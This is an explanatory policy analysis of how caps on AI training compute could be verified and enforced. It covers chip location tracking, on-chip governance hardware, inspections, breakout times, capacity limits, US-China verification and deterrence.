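Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool estimates a chip's location from signal delays and data about the server (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips. If they were all H100s, they would make up about 0.5% of the computing power sold by the end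 of 2025.

Fleet Intelligence is a weaker safeguard than a mechanism on the chip. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes it as a small program on the customer's server that sends data to an Nvidia service, with no built-in GPS and no off-switch. A customer who meant to smuggle chips would control that server. Nvidia also plans to inspect some sites but had not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

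No American law yet requires chips to report their location. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering such a requirement on 3 December.

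Even if the act passes, chipmakers may not have to change their chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that companies could use inspections or their own declarations instead of location signals. The act also would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip. Congressman Bill Foster, a former chip designer and one of the act's sponsors, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would make each advanced chip check its licence before operating (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026).

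The American chip industry's trade association called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but never put it in writing. Nvidia's decision to make customers use its own tool is better evidence than either statement. It shows that location checks are practical when customers cooperate, but not that the checks would withstand an attack by a government.

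### How long until most chips have them?

Two estimates cover the mechanisms that need new hardware:

| Estimate | Development | Spread | Total | If work began in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne and colleagues (2024) | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years | Mid-2032 to late 2034 |
| Petrie and Aarne (2025) | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years | Mid-2030 to late 2034 |

The two estimates are not independent, since Onni Aarne worked on both. Both count from when chipmakers begin serious work. If chipmakers had begun when the earlier estimate appeared in January 2024, the fastest case would have had the mechanisms developed by mid-2025. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed FLOP counters among the mechanisms without a working prototype. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for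 this decade, but that now looks unachievable.

Even the later dates are too optimistic for a cap. Petrie and Aarne's figure for how long the mechanisms would take to spread covers only the time until old chips stop being useful for developing the most advanced models. A violator could still use those chips to break a cap. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year. Petrie and Aarne add that replacement would take longer if growth in computing power slowed, which a strict cap might well cause.

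Engineers could save time by adding devices to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it. Petrie and Aarne suggested replacing the card that connects a server's chips to the network with one that also acts as the guarantee processor. Outside companies might be able to build the replacement without much help from Nvidia. However, an added part is easier to disconnect than one inside the chip, and someone has to find each existing chip, including the hidden ones, before retrofitting it.

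New firmware, like the version that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, would be faster still, but it would need the manufacturer's signature.

### Can a chip be secure against its owner?

A chip that enforces a cap has to withstand attacks by its owner, who can keep it in a laboratory for months, whereas most computer security protects an owner's machine from outsiders. Security researchers have reason to doubt that a chip can do this. They have repeatedly found ways into Intel's SGX, a protected area on ordinary processors, and the makers of confidential-computing products generally do not claim to stop sophisticated physical attacks.

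*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends a standard closer to that of nuclear inspections, in which tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find later. It argues that perfect security is the wrong standard, given how different attackers would act. Companies trying to avoid the rules would mostly attack the software, which existing protections can make difficult. Criminal groups might attack some chips physically. A state could defeat the protection on almost any single chip, but would find it uneconomic to repeat the work on thousands. It would do better to corrupt the design or the factory, which would affect every chip made there, so inspectors would also have to monitor production.

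How convincing this is depends on the cap. Breaking into the 80,000 H100s needed to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in a year would probably be impractical even for a state. But a state laboratory might be able to break into the 80 needed to exceed 10²⁴, and inspectors checking a sample from millions of chips would be unlikely to pick one of those 80.

Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures that make tampering visible to be enough for verifying what chips have already done, since nobody could tamper with a large number of chips unnoticed. For promises about future use, they want an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can get around the rules. A hard cap needs the second kind, because a forbidden model may already exist by the time an inspector notices a broken seal.

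### Why China objects

China rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers proposed tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. According to Free Times, China still cites the episode as a reason to distrust Western verification technology.

The objection has substance, because whoever issues the licences for a country's chips can shut down its AI industry, and the operator of the landmarks can declare those chips to be in the wrong place. Fleet Intelligence will not reassure Beijing either, since Nvidia expanded its use to help the US government keep chips out of China. Petrie and colleagues expect export controls to be one of the main drivers of flexHEG's development. Export controls could therefore help get the technology built while making it less acceptable to China, whose consent matters most.

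The proposed remedy is to share control. American and Chinese experts would review the designs together, take sample chips apart to check that they matched the designs, and monitor the factories. Changes to the rules would need several governments' signatures, and chips would accept landmarks run by different states. A chip whose licence had expired could still work for a permanent list of permitted uses, such as running approved models. The chips could also be set to verify but not enforce, which would avoid giving any government a new way to coerce another, but would leave the chips unable to stop a training run.

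China would still have to trust that the chips it received were the same as the samples it had examined. The United States would have the same problem with chips from Huawei. Either country could also leave the system gradually by making chips without the mechanism.

### The gap each function would close

| Function | What it would add to a cap | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Notice within hours or days that a registered chip has left its building or country, instead of at the next inspection | What the chip computes, and chips that nobody registered |
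| Signed records | A count that a developer could not falsify by inventing its utilisation or number of tokens | Work on chips without the mechanism, brought in as data |
| Expiring licences | A way to make smuggled chips useless, and to stop chips whose owner refuses inspection | Chips with the mechanism removed, and runs finished before the licence expires |
| Counters that stop a run | Prevention: the chips would halt before a run passed the cap, even if no inspector had noticed it | Models built from parts that each stay within the cap |

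Location checks are likely to be ready first, and they would help most where inspections are weakest. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to check hundreds of thousands of chips before they were likely to notice that 80 were missing, while landmarks could contact all 20 million chips in the registry every day. But a smuggled chip would stop responding, just as a chip does when it breaks or loses its connection. If one chip in a thousand were silent on an ordinary day, the authority would have to find the 80 smuggled chips among 20,000 others that were silent for ordinary reasons.

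## Can a cap bind before those mechanisms are deployed?

A government can enforce a high cap on training compute without trusted chips if it can put inspectors in data centres and switch off any machines the inspectors cannot check. The lowest cap that looks realistic for a government policing its own companies is about 10²⁶ FLOP. Even a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is uncertain between the United States and China, because each would have to rule out a large secret data centre in the other's territory.

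### Guarding the chips instead of trusting them

Gathering chips in monitored sites gives inspectors fewer places to watch and makes the chips easier to disable. The MIRI draft agreement suggests inspectors should be able to reach any site from an international airport within 12 hours. If a country kept its chips in too many places, the agreement's technical body could tell it to merge some sites.

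Rehousing the chips would mainly take space and electricity. A million H100s would need about 1,450 MW of capacity, nearly five times what xAI's Colossus draws. Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months to plan and build, but the draft gives countries 120 days. Scher and colleagues concede that countries might have to build more capacity first, and until then the displaced chips would presumably have to stay off. If the American government took ownership of the chips, it would have to compensate their owners, and a million H100s cost about $31 billion.

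Their detailed timetable is slower than the one in the treaty text. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, clusters of 100 by day 100, and clusters of 16 only in the second year. Small clusters are slow, which limits the danger of registering them late. At 40% utilisation, 100 H100s need 292 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and 16 need about five years.

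Resident inspectors have precedents in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two at every commercial nuclear plant. Suppose the United States and China each kept two inspectors on duty around the clock at every monitored data centre. Filling one post day and night takes about five people, so each site would need 20:

| Sites to staff | Number of sites | Inspectors | Yearly cost at $200,000 each |
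|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres above 10 MW | 335–1,325 | 6,700–26,500 | $1.3–5.3 billion |
| All data centres above 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | 200,000–600,000 | $40–120 billion |

These are upper estimates, since many of the data centres hold no AI chips. Even so, the second row suggests that it would be very hard to find enough staff to enforce a strict cap unless owners first moved their chips into fewer buildings.

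Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than paying salaries. Armies and intelligence agencies will not want foreign inspectors near their computers, so the draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automation and less foreign access. A government that wanted to cheat would have an obvious reason to do it at those sites.

Switching chips off gives the clearest assurance, because an inspector can confirm that a building draws no power without learning anything about its software. But at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, idling 100,000 H100s would cost $4.8 million a day, or $1.75 billion a year. Idling all 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost about $350 billion a year. An authority could afford to do this at a few suspicious sites, or everywhere for a short time in an emergency.

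### Breakout in three days

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to complete a forbidden run after starting to break the rule. It can be very short when the violator already has the chips. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s to answer customers' questions, which a cap on training permits. One evening it loads a training program instead. An inspector visits at one random moment each month:

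| Cap | Time to complete the run | Chance that the inspector arrives during it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 1% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 10% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 292 days | Nearly 100% |

Monthly visits would usually come too late to stop a run that exceeds either of the two lower caps. The inspector might still find traces of the run, but the company would already have the model, a file it can copy and hide.

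The authority also needs time to respond. Under the MIRI draft, a country accused of a violation has five days to explain itself. If the accuser is not satisfied, it can ask for a challenge inspection, and the accused country has 24 hours to open the site once the Executive Council approves. Even if the council decided at once, the process could take up to six days, and 100,000 H100s could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. That is 20 times a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and twice a cap of 10²⁵, but 2% of a cap of 10²⁷.

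Under a low cap, the people watching the chips would therefore need standing authority to cut the power, and the operator would have to let them. Live power readings would help them notice a change within minutes. Slow links between groups of chips would also help, because the operator might have to rewire the building in view of the cameras before training a large model. Customers would notice if 100,000 chips stopped serving them, but the operator could avoid an obvious outage by training on a third of its chips for nine days.

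None of this stops a government that expels the inspectors and trains openly. Other countries would then have to intervene before the run finished.

### When counting chips is enough

A low enough capacity cap would make the breakout so long that inspectors only had to count chips. To make a forbidden run take at least a year at 40% utilisation, the largest permitted holding would be:

| Cap on training | Largest holding | Separate owners needed for OpenAI's 2025 capacity |
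|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 H100s | 22 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 H100s | About 2,100 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 H100s | About 21,000 |

The last column divides up the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The limits would have to be halved if violators could train in an 8-bit format.

Only the first row describes a rule that an AI industry could operate under. Miotti and colleagues propose a stricter rule, a ban on clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s. A cluster at that limit would need eight years to exceed their training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. But a company could train one model across ten such clusters, so either the limit has to apply to each owner's total capacity or inspectors have to check the links between sites.

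A limit on each site would barely affect users, because small groups of chips can run the models they use. A limit on each owner would break up the largest AI companies or force them to rent chips from rivals. Owners could still pool their chips secretly, although this would involve more people and more contracts.

Capacity caps work much less well between governments, because a state can commandeer every chip in its territory. For a limit on chips to enforce a training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP regardless of how the chips are used, each country would have to hold fewer than 80,000 H100s. The United States has received about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022. If that share applies to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the country would have to give up more than 99% of its chips. The MIRI draft would require much less. Its Executive Council could limit yearly chip production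 to stop countries from stockpiling for a breakout, but existing chips would stay in use.

### Three settings

The lowest enforceable cap depends on how much compute a violator could use without the authority knowing. The estimates below allow a year for the run and assume 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format:

| Setting | Main methods | Violation most likely to escape | Lowest cap likely to hold |
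|---|---|---|---|
| One government and its own companies | Compulsory reports, cloud bills, audits, registry, searches, prosecution | Training hidden in a large company's accounts | About 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Allies who control the chip supply | The same at home; export controls, factory counts and satellites abroad | A run on smuggled chips, or any run in China | About 10²⁷ FLOP outside China |
| The United States and China | Monitored sites, resident inspectors, satellites, intelligence | A secret state data centre | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |

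A government enforcing a cap on its own companies can enter any building in its territory, demand sales records and imprison people who lie to it. A company would struggle to hide a large data centre under those conditions, so it would do better to hide a training run among its declared work. If it had a million H100s and could misreport 1% of their time over a year, it could hide 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the equivalent of 10,000 H100s running all year. Audits that cut the misreported share to 0.1% would reduce this to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

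A cap of 10²⁵ is therefore possible if audits become very good or employees are likely to report violations. A cap of 10²⁴ would need more precise accounts than anyone has yet demonstrated at this scale. The cap would also miss companies that train abroad and any army the government exempts.

The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are allies who control the chip supply, and they could share registries and cloud records and accept each other's inspectors with less fear of espionage. Taiwan's diplomatic status complicates this, but Scher and colleagues point to a workable precedent. Taiwan does not belong to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, yet it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

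These allies could refuse to sell chips to countries that rejected the cap. Breaking a 10²⁷ cap within a year would then take 80,000 smuggled H100s, worth about $2.5 billion. That would be difficult for most countries, although the unexplained gap at the Singaporean company Megaspeed was already about 50,000 chips. A lower cap would be much easier to break with smuggled chips.

Supply controls cannot impose a cap on China, which already has too many chips. Epoch AI estimates that China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents bought legally and 660,000 smuggled. A training run using all of them could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 16 days. The allies could slow the growth of China's chip stock, but only an agreement would let their inspectors see what China was doing with the chips it already has.

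An agreement between the United States and China would open declared sites to both sides and let inspectors track new chips from the factory. Chips that either government hid before signing would remain a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year.

To rule out a violation at such a site, the cap would have to be above 1.25 × 10²⁷, or above 2.5 × 10²⁷ if the violator trained in an 8-bit format. All four proposed caps are lower, though the 10²⁷ cap is close. It would hold if neither country could hide 80,000 H100s, or 40,000 if they were training in an 8-bit format. A government might reasonably accept that risk, but under a cap of 10²⁴ it would have to believe that its rival had not hidden 80 H100s.

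### Why experts give different answers

Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today. By contrast, *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, classifies rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if governments adopted them immediately, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Aaron Scher worked on both reports, although Harack and colleagues note that not all their co-authors endorse every claim.

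The two reports set different standards for verification. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could enter the buildings, and anything they could not check would be switched off. Harack and colleagues want a system that governments would accept even for secret military and intelligence work. They also make pessimistic technical assumptions, for example that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss, and that algorithms improve rapidly.

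Their preferred system would check computations without showing them to the other side. It would work roughly like this:

1. Hardware in the data centre makes a short digital fingerprint of all the code and data that the chips use.
2. The operator gives the fingerprints to the other country and keeps the code and data secret.
3. Later, the operator sends the code and data to a neutral data centre that both countries helped build and secure.
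4. Computers there confirm that the material matches the fingerprints, test whether it complied with the agreement and report only the result.

The fingerprints could come from the confidential-computing features on some current chips or from new devices in the network. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chip after as little as several months of focused work, much sooner than they could add new functions inside it. The cost and difficulty of using the network devices on a large scale are still unknown. The fingerprints would also provide no information about a data centre that neither inspectors nor spies had found.

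Baker and colleagues are also cautiously optimistic. They describe six layers of verification, one based on functions inside the chip, two on devices outside it, and three on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Each layer could in principle check the whole agreement. The three that depend on people could provide some assurance soon. A violator could probably get around the other three until researchers solve several open problems, and Baker and colleagues give no date for when that will happen.

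Their framework also covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. At 40% utilisation, 3,000 H100s would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Their conclusions are therefore relevant to caps of 10²⁵ FLOP and above but offer little support for the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴.

Koopmanschap and Barten accept that physical access and shutdown would be enough at known sites. They disagree with Scher and colleagues mainly about how much confidence a search for hidden sites can provide. Doubts about the search are better supported for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because nobody has shown that it can find 80 chips in a country that is hiding them.

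### Adding weak methods together

An authority can catch most violations by combining several imperfect methods. Suppose it has five, and each catches 30% of violations. If they fail independently, the share that escapes all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rates.

Methods rarely fail independently, however. Suppose that a fifth of violations take place at remote military sites with their own power and carefully chosen staff, where none of the five methods works. To keep its average of 30%, each method must catch 37.5% of the rest. The share that escapes is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625⁵, or about 28%. If half of all violations took place at such sites, about 51% would escape:

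| Violations that no method can detect | Average success of each method | Share escaping all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 17% |
| One fifth | 30% | 28% |
| Half | 30% | 51% |

The real figure could be worse, because a government that knows about the blind spot will put its data centre there rather than choose a site at random.

This weakens the case for counting Baker and colleagues' six layers as largely independent. A state that hires only loyal people and watches them closely makes whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence all less effective. Satellite images and electricity records both work poorly on small sites. Adding a method that fails for a different reason would help more than adding another of the same kind. For example, a registry can reveal missing chips even if everyone at the secret site is loyal.

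Using several detection methods also increases false alarms. If each of five independent methods wrongly flags 5% of honest operators, about 23% of them will be flagged at least once. Baker and colleagues suggest that the authority respond to ambiguous evidence in steps, first asking for an explanation, then investigating, demanding more intrusive checks, ordering a temporary shutdown or imposing a partial penalty. This protects honest operators, but a dishonest one with 100,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run while the authority was still seeking an explanation.

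### Would the penalty be worth risking?

A cap can deter violations even if the authority sometimes misses them. In the simplest model, a violator holds back when:

chance of detection × chance of a response × penalty > gain from the violation

If the authority detects 72% of violations, as in the middle row above, and there is a 50% chance that anyone acts on the evidence, the penalty has to be about 2.8 times the gain to deter a violation. If a company expected to gain €2 billion from a forbidden model, the €600 million fine in the earlier example would not deter it even if the fine were certain. A national cap would probably need prison sentences for executives and the power to confiscate chips and models.

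Punishing a state is much harder. As a last resort if sanctions fail, the MIRI draft would let countries sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by force. The attacker would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat had gone, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes on it in June 2025.

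Both precedents involve a country without nuclear weapons. An air strike on a Chinese or American data centre would risk a nuclear war, so neither government could be sure the other would carry out the threat. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the non-proliferation treaty.

Another obstacle is that the draft requires the Executive Council's consensus for a challenge inspection, so the United States or China could veto one in its own territory. The other country might treat the veto as evidence of guilt, and the draft would allow it to act alone on credible evidence, but it would have to decide without the inspection that was meant to settle the matter.

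Preventing a violator from gaining anything may work better than threatening a penalty. If inspectors can cut the power before a run is finished, the violator gets no model and has little reason to start. This gives countries another reason to gather chips where they can be disabled quickly. This approach does not help against a hidden site, where deterrence depends on discovery and on the violator expecting a severe response.

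### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, according to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections were also an opportunity for spying. The two numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, and no scientific calculation could have settled the difference. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

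The same bargain could arise over compute. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, far more than either side proposed in 1963. But if intelligence agencies listed 1,000 suspicious buildings and could not rank them, 20 inspections would have only a 2% chance of including the one that hid a data centre. Negotiators who could not agree on more access might leave the runs that are hardest to verify out of the treaty. The equivalent of the 1963 treaty would be a cap of around 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller runs unrestricted.

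The comparison fails in two ways. First, an underground explosion sends a signal through the earth that foreign instruments can pick up, so inspectors have some idea where to look, but a hidden training run may send no signal beyond its own building. Second, a fixed cap on compute would permit more capable models as algorithms improved, whereas the ban on atmospheric tests continued to cover the same tests. That ban left out underground tests, and the two countries did not agree to limit those to 150 kilotons until 1974, 11 years later. A cap on compute might not remain useful for that long while governments negotiated the rest.

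The article also explains why inspecting a data centre is more delicate than inspecting a missile silo. A silo is easy to recognise and has few other uses. At the other extreme, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and its owner has legitimate secrets to protect. A large AI cluster falls between the two, because the building is conspicuous but the same chips may serve customers, train a permitted model and analyse intelligence. Better analytical tools would help inspectors find violations, but also infer secrets from records that seem harmless. The article therefore suggests checks that reveal only whether a country complied, but treats their effectiveness against a capable state as unproven.

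The article considers an easier first step, an agreement in which the United States and China declare their largest training runs in advance and allow them to be monitored, but can still carry them out. Both might welcome notice of each other's runs if they expected the competition to stay close. But a country that expected a short lead to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival even that notice.
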